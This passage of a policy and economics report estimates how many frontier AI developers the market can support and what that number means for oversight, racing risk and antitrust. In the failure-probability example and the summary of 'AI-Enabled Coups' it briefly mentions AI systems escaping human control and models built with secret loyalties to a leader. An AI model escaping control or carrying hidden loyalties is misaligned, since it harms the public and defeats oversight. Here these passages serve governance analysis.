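| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 26% |
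| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10% |

The Herfindahl index among these five is about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 developers of equal size. Together they had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 38 per cent of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation worldwide. If new chips take six months to enter operation instead of three, the world total is 12 million and the five developers' share is about half. The remaining chips ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models and other workloads.

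Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports a warning from Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, that three companies control two thirds of AI compute. This figure sounds contradictory because it describes who controls compute rather than who uses it. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips but rented many of them to others, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the chips they used.

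OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent labs, are taking a growing share of the world's AI compute. Together they had 15 to 20 per cent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they reach 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. The world's total may less than triple each year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate and the two labs still quadrupled their compute every year, they would pass half of the total in about two years.

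Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes much the same forecast in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026). He says that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for these two companies, and argues that they can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. A megawatt of computing costs roughly $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. This could price out smaller developers even if nobody refuses to sell them chips. But his argument depends on the high earnings lasting, and Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute has already fallen from its peak.

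### What current revenue can support

Estimating how many frontier developers the market can support requires knowing the market's size and the cost of frontier research, and neither is known precisely. For market size, *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View that all generative AI earns close to $200 billion a year.

| Input | Value | Basis |
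|---|---|---|
| Narrow market | $120bn a year | Anthropic's run rate of $80bn in October plus OpenAI's $40bn in August |
| Broad market | $200bn a year | Exponential View's estimate |
| A leading developer's compute | $40bn a year | Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, annualised |
| Research share of compute | 30, 50 or 70% | About 50% at OpenAI and 60% at Anthropic in 2025 |
| Research cost F | $12bn, $20bn or $28bn a year | Compute times research share, without salaries |

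The narrow market leaves out Google and every smaller developer. The broad one may count some money twice, once when a customer pays an application company and again when that company pays for a model. The research share could have risen or fallen since 2025, because customer use has grown sharply but Patel says the labs are shifting compute from serving to research.

The table applies the three formulas from earlier sections. For the tolerance rule, it uses a margin of 20 per cent, so an efficient developer needs sales of six times F. For Sutton's formula, b, the steepness of the cost of quality, is calculated from what each developer spends on research, assuming that four developers now compete.

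| Research cost F | Market | Tolerance rule | Free entry | Sutton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12bn | $120bn | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| $12bn | $200bn | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| $20bn | $120bn | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| $20bn | $200bn | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| $28bn | $120bn | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| $28bn | $200bn | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The tolerance rule gives one or two developers in most rows because research is expensive relative to sales. Three developers with annual research budgets of $20 billion each spend $40 billion a year more than one would, which is a fifth of customer spending in the broad market. The extra cost was 6 per cent in the example that introduced the rule. On cost alone, the industry is currently fairly close to a natural monopoly. More than one developer survives because prices are far above the cost of serving. If half of Anthropic's compute serves customers, its revenue is about 3.4 times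 the cost of that compute.

Free entry and Sutton's formula give such similar numbers of developers because both use the same ratio of research to sales. But if the broad market grew tenfold, free entry would allow ten developers, assuming research budgets stayed at $20 billion. With Sutton's formula there would still be three, because each developer would raise its budget in step with the market.

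The earlier scaling exponent of 0.155 suggested a b of 6.5 and room for five developers. With that b, each of the five would spend about 4 per cent of the market, or $8 billion, on research, which is below the lowest estimate of F here. Customers may reward quality more than that calculation assumed, in which case fewer than five developers can survive. Or developers may be spending for the larger market they expect next year, in which case the market has room for more of them than today's revenue suggests.

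The second explanation must be at least partly right. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If the broad market doubles to $400 billion by the time this year's research pays off, it could support 3.8 to 5.8 developers under free entry.

Anthropic's accounts provide a check that doesn't depend on a theory of competition. In the third quarter, its costs other than compute ran at about $18 billion a year, excluding stock-based pay and charitable donations. If those costs and research spending are fixed, serving costs rise in proportion to sales, and half of compute goes to research, Anthropic would break even at sales of about $54 billion a year. The narrow market has room for 2.2 firms of that size and the broad market for 3.7. Changing the research share to 30 or 70 per cent moves the break-even point only to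 $51 billion or $56 billion, because compute spending that doesn't go to research goes to serving. The number of firms therefore depends more on the size of the market than on the uncertain split between training and serving.

AI revenue seems able to support two to five frontier developers over the next few years. A reasonable estimate of the total is slightly higher, three to six, because Meta, Amazon and SpaceX can fund research from their other businesses and Chinese developers have a partly separate home market. Reaching ten would require research budgets to stop growing while sales kept rising. For only one to remain, something other than today's costs would have to drive out the others.

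### How this compares with published forecasts

Few people have published a number, and some of those who have are describing the present as much as the future.

| Source | Number | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | About three or four | Runs one of them |
| Gil | Three or four clear winners among seven core developers | Invests in AI companies |
| Goldstein and Salib | Roughly four now, with entry getting cheaper | None apparent |
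| Patel | Two with most of the world's compute by 2028 | Sells research on the industry |

Amodei's and Gil's numbers fall in the lower half of the three-to-six range. Patel's forecast also fits the range, because a developer could stay within six months of the best with a modest share of the world's chips, as Moonshot has done. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, predicts that the American industry will become less competitive but gives no number. Goldstein and Salib's view is the hardest to reconcile with the range, since cheaper entry should eventually take the total above six. For that to happen, research budgets would have to grow more slowly than they have so far.

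### Whether rivals could stop one another

A frontier developer is independent if no rival owns or controls it and no rival could stop it by withholding chips, money or models. Most of the leading developers meet the ownership condition, but several rely on rivals for at least one of these inputs.

Anthropic is the best-documented case. According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026, with an option to add up to $20 billion. In turn, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing over a decade. Google holds about 14 per cent of Anthropic, though that figure comes from a weak source, BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation*.

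These stakes don't give their holders control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which most holders of its non-voting shares are strategic business partners. The founders' company will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest generally chooses a majority of the board.

The supply contracts give rivals more power over Anthropic than their shares do. Parekh lists commitments from an October draft of Anthropic's prospectus: $111 billion to Google's cloud, $110 billion to Amazon, $31 billion to Microsoft, and over $160 billion to lease Google-designed chips through the chipmaker Broadcom. About 44 per cent of the roughly $610 billion total depends on Google. Anthropic also said it had sought more capacity than its cloud partners would provide, and that they increasingly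 saw it as a competitor. Google probably couldn't stop Anthropic while Amazon kept supplying it, but it could set Anthropic back severely.

Google has reasons not to, since it would lose a very large customer and damage its own investment. Amazon also has a lot to lose. It raised the value of its Anthropic holding by about $50.5 billion in a single quarter, according to a filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But a company that profits from its rival's success has less reason to compete hard against it. PitchBook (2026) adds that Anthropic relies on the same two companies for both capital and sales, so if either pulled back, its revenue and its shareholder base would both suffer.

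OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft. According to a news item in The Information's *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost*, Microsoft has spent more than $100 billion on OpenAI, including $13 billion of investment and the cost of building and running data centres. OpenAI has since added Amazon and Google as suppliers, which makes it less dependent on Microsoft, but Google is also a direct rival at the frontier.

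SpaceX is a stranger case because it rents compute to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 provided about half of SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025. At $15 billion, the rent would cover three quarters of a $20 billion research budget, so it could allow SpaceXAI to keep training frontier models. SpaceX could equally decide that renting out chips is a better business than training models. However, it plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, which suggests that it still intends to compete as a developer.

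Google DeepMind is the most independent of the leading developers because Google designs its own chips and owns its data centres. But Google, like the others, needs advanced packaging, and Akimitsu reports that TSMC does about 90 per cent of that work. Three companies make all the fast memory. None of these suppliers is a rival developer, so depending on them doesn't reduce the number of independent developers. However, an earthquake or a war in Taiwan could halt the growth of all the developers at once.

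National governments also have power over several developers at once. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American, and nearly all their closest foreign rivals are Chinese. Perhaps only two governments, then, could order a frontier developer to stop, however many developers there are.

Two to four of the three to six frontier developers count as independent if the supply test is applied strictly. Google passes, and so does OpenAI as long as it can make its suppliers compete with one another. Anthropic is a borderline case. Moonshot fails if it needs its rivals' outputs to train its models, and its access to American chips depends on the US government.

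### A financing bust

A loss of funding is the most likely cause of a sudden fall in the number of independent frontier developers. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a collapse like those of the railway era could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

A rough stress test of Anthropic's published commitments assumes that its revenue stays at $80 billion a year, its other costs stay at $18 billion a year, and it raises no more money. Under its contracts, it owes $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, and then about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030 if the payments are evenly spread. Starting with $146.6 billion available, it would run out of money in about the spring of 2030. If revenue halved to $40 billion a year, it would run out in the autumn of 2028.

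Serving costs might fall along with sales, and Anthropic could rent out spare capacity or renegotiate. But most of the large cloud contracts are noncancelable, and the companies on the other side of them are the ones best placed to buy Anthropic. If Google bought it, the Herfindahl index for compute among the five developers would rise from about 2,220 to 3,220, which is like going from 4.5 equal-sized developers to 3.1. If Amazon bought it, the index for those five wouldn't change, but there would be one fewer independent developer.

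Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* gives a reason to expect that a bust would concentrate the AI industry more than earlier busts concentrated other industries. Past infrastructure booms eventually spread their benefits widely, but AI lacks the conditions that made this possible, and consolidation after a bust may favour the companies that own the infrastructure. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because anyone can keep using them if their developer fails. That would help customers and researchers, but a model that nobody improves would drop out of the six-month group within a release or two.

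A bust doesn't look imminent from Anthropic's position alone, but smaller developers with less cash would be in trouble sooner.

### Governments and the research lead

Export controls could remove the Chinese developers from the count. If losing overseas chips slows Moonshot to one release a year, its average lag rises to about nine months and it no longer meets the rule. Chinese chips are the obvious alternative. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that DeepSeek plans a large order from Huawei, but that component shortages could delay the order.

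The same page shows why state-backed money may add fewer developers than expected. Abu Dhabi's G42 was considering American ownership to protect its access to chips, so a wealthy backer had not been enough to make it independent. Money still helps a company that can get chips. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, secured a $30 billion loan, enough for a year and a half of research at $20 billion a year. The economist Sumit Sharma mentions recent talk of the US government taking a stake in leading AI companies, and objects that this would weaken market discipline. Such stakes would give competitors a common owner without changing the number of developers.

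A growing research lead would shrink the list more slowly. In the two-developer model, a follower that has half the leader's compute and can't copy the leader goes from 4.5 to 7.7 months behind within a year, passing the six-month limit. At the end of 2025, Meta had a little over half of OpenAI's compute and SpaceXAI had about a third. If AI research comes to depend mainly on how many chips are available to run it, Meta and SpaceXAI would be the most likely of the five to drop out.

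## What the number of developers means for oversight

The market seems able to support three to six frontier developers, few enough for a government to know each one well. Whether a government should prefer more or fewer depends on what it most wants to prevent.

| | About twenty developers | Three to six | One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Occasional, at most firms | Regular, at every firm | Continuous |
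| Pairs of firms that must trust each other in an agreement | 190 | 3 to 15 | None |
| Pressure from rivals to cut safety work | Strong | Strong if the leaders are close | None, except from abroad |
| If a developer's models fail | Customers switch | Customers switch, if rivals have spare chips | No substitute |
| Rivals a regulator can compare | Many | Two to five | None |
| Power over the state and the public | Spread out | Considerable | Very great |

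The work of inspecting developers is a weak reason to want fewer of them. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. At that rate, assessing each developer twice a year would take about six full-time staff for five developers, and just over thirty for all 28 firms that released models in 2025. Agreement among developers is harder to achieve, because a single firm that refuses to join can undermine it for the rest.

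The effect of a developer's failure depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each of four developers has a 2 per cent chance a year of a serious failure, independently of the others. If the failure is a system escaping human control, one is enough to cause serious harm, and the chance that at least one of the four fails in a given year is 7.8 per cent. If the failure is a fault that forces a developer to withdraw its models, customers lose access to all four developers' models only if all four fail in the same year, and the chance of that is less than one in six million. Real developers share suppliers and methods, so their failures would be less independent than in this example.

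Having several developers also lets a regulator compare them, which economists call yardstick competition. If one developer insists that a safety test takes six months and a competitor has run it in six weeks, the regulator can ask the first to explain the difference. A regulator with only one developer has to rely largely on what that developer tells it.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple formal argument for having fewer developers. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

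A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

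s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by being careless.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2, so capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
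|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Removing a team matters most when there are few to begin with. Enmity between teams matters about as much as their number. If five teams know only their own capabilities, halving enmity (e) lowers the risk from 67 to 44 per cent, more than merging them into three teams would. Extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters much more than precautions. When the relative importance of skill (μ) is 5 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent if each knows only its own capability. Only weak teams skimp on precautions then, and with five teams the winner is unlikely to be weak.

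In this model, information is dangerous because it lets teams see when taking more risk would help them win. When all capabilities are public, the leader's precautions equal its lead over the second team divided by e, so the winner takes few precautions if its lead is narrow. Today's frontier developers are close in capability, which is the more dangerous case.

These results depend on the assumptions that the race has one finish line and that only the winner's precautions matter. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy leaders, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover dominant. So far, the evidence on fast followers supports that objection. The model also treats a lone team as perfectly safe, since a team without rivals has no reason to skimp on precautions. But real developers can cause accidents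 through ignorance or overconfidence, and a monopolist would have no competitor to point out its mistakes.

### Models in which firms can respond

The teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when the hazard is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and both slow down out of self-interest. At hazard levels in between, either outcome is possible.

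The hazard at which two racing firms would jointly gain from holding back is higher than most of the public would like. Suppose that racing side by side raises both firms' profits by 30 per cent a year, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing firm's capability. By the model's formula, the two firms are jointly better off holding back only if racing carries a hazard of at least 15 per cent a year. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and any concern for other people would lower this threshold.

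Here secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems closer to the present industry, where developers watch one another's releases and may keep their best models internal for months. That is a reason to give evaluators access to internal models, though if they published everything they found, a lagging developer could still learn exactly when a gamble would be worthwhile.

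*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative figures for the number of firms. In its model, each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. The calculation covers the period between the arrival of AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

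| Labs | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, one of which holds back alone | not given | 57% |
| Three, under a common rule on research | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts, because the 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. Comparing the rows is still useful. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a rule that binds all three lowers it by 69. If racing is the main worry, a government would do better to regulate the developers it has than to hope for fewer.

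*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects the result to do more harm than good, because it would suffer from a catastrophe anyway and may as well try to win. Below that number, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, giving each firm more resources can make development safer because firms spend some of the extra on safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that rivals slow down too, but they only reduce research from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute.

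Competition can also make firms too slow to release their systems. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may wait for a rival to take the risks and learn from the result. But premature release becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike, and the leading developers' methods seem fairly similar.

### The case for several projects

If fewer racers are safer, the logical end is a single project, perhaps run by or for the US government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this idea and tentatively rejects it, while stressing that the answer is very uncertain. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

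A single project would reduce racing among Western companies, but Forethought doubts that the benefit would be large. Regulation could also restrain several competing companies, and competition sometimes rewards safety, since firms look for faults in one another's systems and customers want products that work. A single project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling Western chips might create a lead big enough to allow a pause. But it might also push China to pool its own chips and try harder to steal the model, and stopping would be politically awkward if the project's purpose was to beat China.

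Having one project instead of several could also either help or hurt security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would be a more tempting target. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it could also have more staff and buildings for a spy to approach.

Forethought's verdict rests mainly on concern about concentrated power. Competing developers have the expertise to expose one another's abuses and a commercial reason to sell their best models widely. A government could build safeguards into the charter of a single project and require it to let many companies sell access to its models. But the project could drop those rules once it was powerful enough, whereas a company that ignores its customers loses them to a rival.

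Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how the worst abuse, a coup, might happen. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. An AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove that obstacle. Developers could also build secret loyalties into models that others later rely on, or keep the most dangerous capabilities for themselves. They list concentration both between AI projects and within them as risk factors. They recommend, among other things, that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A conspirator would then have to corrupt each provider, and an honest system might expose a corrupted one.

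This protection depends more on how independent the developers are than on how many there are. If three models run in one company's data centres, that company has a way to interfere with all of them. Having several American developers is a limited defence against the American government, because it could give orders to all of them. However, an order to four companies is harder to keep secret than an order to one.

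The racing models and the coup analysis differ mainly over which danger is greater. If the number of developers falls from ten to five, a regulator loses little ability to compare them and little protection against a coup, but racing doesn't decrease much either. A fall from two to one ends domestic racing but also removes the last outside check on the remaining developer.

### Safety testing as a fixed cost

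Oversight also affects how many developers there are to oversee. A developer has to test a model for dangerous abilities, secure it against theft and document the results once, however many people use it. These costs belong in F, the fixed cost in the earlier formulas, and they raise minimum efficient scale. The cost of monitoring users for misuse, however, grows with use.

Suppose the rules cost each developer $100 million a year. At a 10 per cent margin, an efficient firm needs extra sales of eleven times that, or $1.1 billion, to cover this cost.

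| | Developer with $20bn of research | Follower with $216m of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sales needed without the rules | $220bn | $2.4bn |
| Sales needed with the rules | $221bn | $3.5bn |
| Increase | 0.5% | 46% |

The follower's research figure is Z.ai's for the year to June 2025. Under the free-entry formula, the rules leave the number of leaders almost unchanged, at about 3.2 in a market of $200 billion. In a separate market of $10 billion for followers' models, they cut the number of followers that can survive from six to five. Safety rules of this size would do little to reduce the number of frontier developers, but they could reduce the number of followers, which keep frontier prices down.

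Oversight can also burden developers by delaying them. If a leader stays ahead for only three months, a mandatory month of testing takes away a third of its advantage unless rivals have to wait too. Delay harms leaders more because they have more revenue at stake.

Large developers that ask for such rules therefore attract suspicion. In June 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was releasing a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive with fewer firms. A government worried about entry could pay for the tests itself, which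 would keep the cost out of F.

### Thresholds, exemptions and open weights

The more common remedy is to exempt small developers. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26. A university or start-up that trains smaller models is exempt from the heaviest duties.

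A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then two years from now a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using only 1.25 × 10^25, well below California's threshold. Distillation would reduce the compute needed even further. Lowering the threshold every year would solve this, but it would gradually bring in the small developers that the exemption was meant to protect. A government could instead give every new model a cheap screening test and require the full set of tests only for models that do well on dangerous tasks.

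Neither approach reaches a foreign developer that publishes its models' weights. If a rule kept the leading companies from releasing a new cyberattack capability, an open model might offer it about half a year later, based on recent lags, and nobody could recall the weights once people had downloaded them. The delay might be longer if followers depend on distilling the leaders' models.

Half a year can still be useful, because banks and software companies could use the leaders' restricted models in that time to find and repair their own weaknesses. A government could also regulate the hosting companies that run open models commercially, since they are easier to find than the developers' users. That would cover most ordinary customers but not a criminal group with its own chips.

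### The 2026 dispute over slowing down together

Having few developers makes it easier for them to agree on safety, but also to agree not to compete. This conflict became practical on September 12, 2026, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.

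Agreements between competitors to hold back a product can raise antitrust concerns. Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman welcomed a federal framework but said the companies needn't wait for an exemption. Senators had already sought an exemption for AI companies, and at one point secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

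The Trump administration was hostile to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he called this his personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This is much broader than a waiver that would let the companies talk to each other, so the two sides were partly arguing about different requests.

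On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the public statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

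Their distinction is clear in law, but it permits a lab to hold back alone, which achieves the least in the racing models. In Gan's calculation, a lab that does this gets about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. It is also unclear whether a common rule would harm subscribers. Gan notes that it would move compute from research to serving customers, so subscribers might get more use out of today's models but wait longer for better ones. His model has no prices, so it can't show whether they would be better off overall.

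The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long record of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the law allows safety benefits to offset harm to competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for engineers' ban on competitive bidding.

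The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, and were still working on new ones in July 2026. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. The agencies could also promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason, under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harms instead of condemning it outright. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies.

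Sharing test results and agreeing on a common standard are probably allowed. An agreement to train more slowly is much harder to defend, because its whole purpose is to slow progress.

Critics also object that a freeze would protect the companies that propose it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Whether a freeze would protect those companies depends on its design. If the leaders stopped at a fixed level of capability and followers could keep working, a follower six months behind might catch up in about six months, and the leaders would lose their advantage. If every developer had to limit research to the same share of its compute, as in Gan's common rule, the largest would keep their lead and newcomers would find it harder to catch up. Licensing only existing developers to train frontier models would protect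 them most. An agreement that lets others reach the leaders' level is therefore easier to accept as a safety measure, but it leaves less time before another developer reaches that level and has to stop too.

On 29 September the President signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chipmaker Nvidia and five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta). It commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan, who also examines the accord, calculates that raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute would lower the racing risk only from 75 to 54 per cent, because labs would put more of the remainder into research. Under a common rule, the same safety share would lower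 the risk to 4 per cent.

### Remedies for different market structures

The main proposals each suit a different view of how many developers there will be.

| Remedy | Structure it suits | Likely effect on the number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Utility-style rules on price and service | One dominant firm | Makes one firm permanent |
| Merger control | A few firms, some short of money | Prevents a fall through takeovers |
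| Access duties | A few firms that depend on rivals for chips or models | Makes the existing firms more independent |
| Public compute | High entry costs and able teams without money | May add one or two |
| No intervention for now | Several leaders with cheap entry | Leaves it to the market |

Utility-style rules would limit a dominant firm's prices, usually by letting it earn only a set return on its capital. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this encourages a firm to build too much. If a developer may earn 10 per cent on data centres that it can finance at 7 per cent, every extra $10 billion it invests adds $300 million a year in profit. An electric utility's excess capacity is wasted, but a developer could use the extra chips to train more powerful models. A rule meant to control market power might therefore speed up the technology the regulator is struggling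 to oversee.

Merger control is best suited to a market of three to six firms, particularly after a loss of funding. But blocking a sale doesn't make a failing developer profitable. If regulators stopped Google or Amazon from buying a bankrupt Anthropic, those companies might still acquire its staff and chips through separate contracts. Authorities would therefore have to examine hiring deals and supply contracts as well as takeovers. In the racing models, some mergers also reduce danger, so a safety regulator and a competition regulator might want opposite decisions on the same case.

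Access duties could require cloud companies to supply chips to rival developers on the terms they give their own, or require developers to sell their best models to competitors. The duty on chips addresses Anthropic's dependence on Google and Amazon. The duty on models is riskier, since it would make distillation easier, spread dangerous abilities, and reduce the temporary profits that pay for research. Gan finds a surprising advantage in an extreme version that requires every lab to publish its capability research immediately, because no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. The result fails if publication is late or incomplete, and foreign developers would get the research too.

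Governments could also offer public compute to universities and new companies. Funding is a serious obstacle at the frontier, where $1 billion a year would cover only a twentieth of a $20 billion research budget. The same money would go much further in safety research and independent testing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in a cautious public developer, which could improve safety partly by encouraging private rivals to be careful. But a public developer would add another competitor, and a government that had spent tens of billions on it would face pressure to win. If it did win, the state would control the leading model, which is one of the outcomes Forethought fears.

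Goldstein and Salib would leave market power alone for now and regulate dangerous uses directly. Waiting is reasonable if the only harm is overcharging, given current prices and the turnover among leading developers, because a later government can cut prices or open up supply. Waiting is much riskier if AI research gives one company a lead that nobody can close. By the time its dominance showed up in market shares, the company might have better analysts, lobbyists and cyber capabilities than the agency trying to regulate it. A government can wait more safely if it already requires developers to report their compute, their revenue and the capabilities of their internal models.
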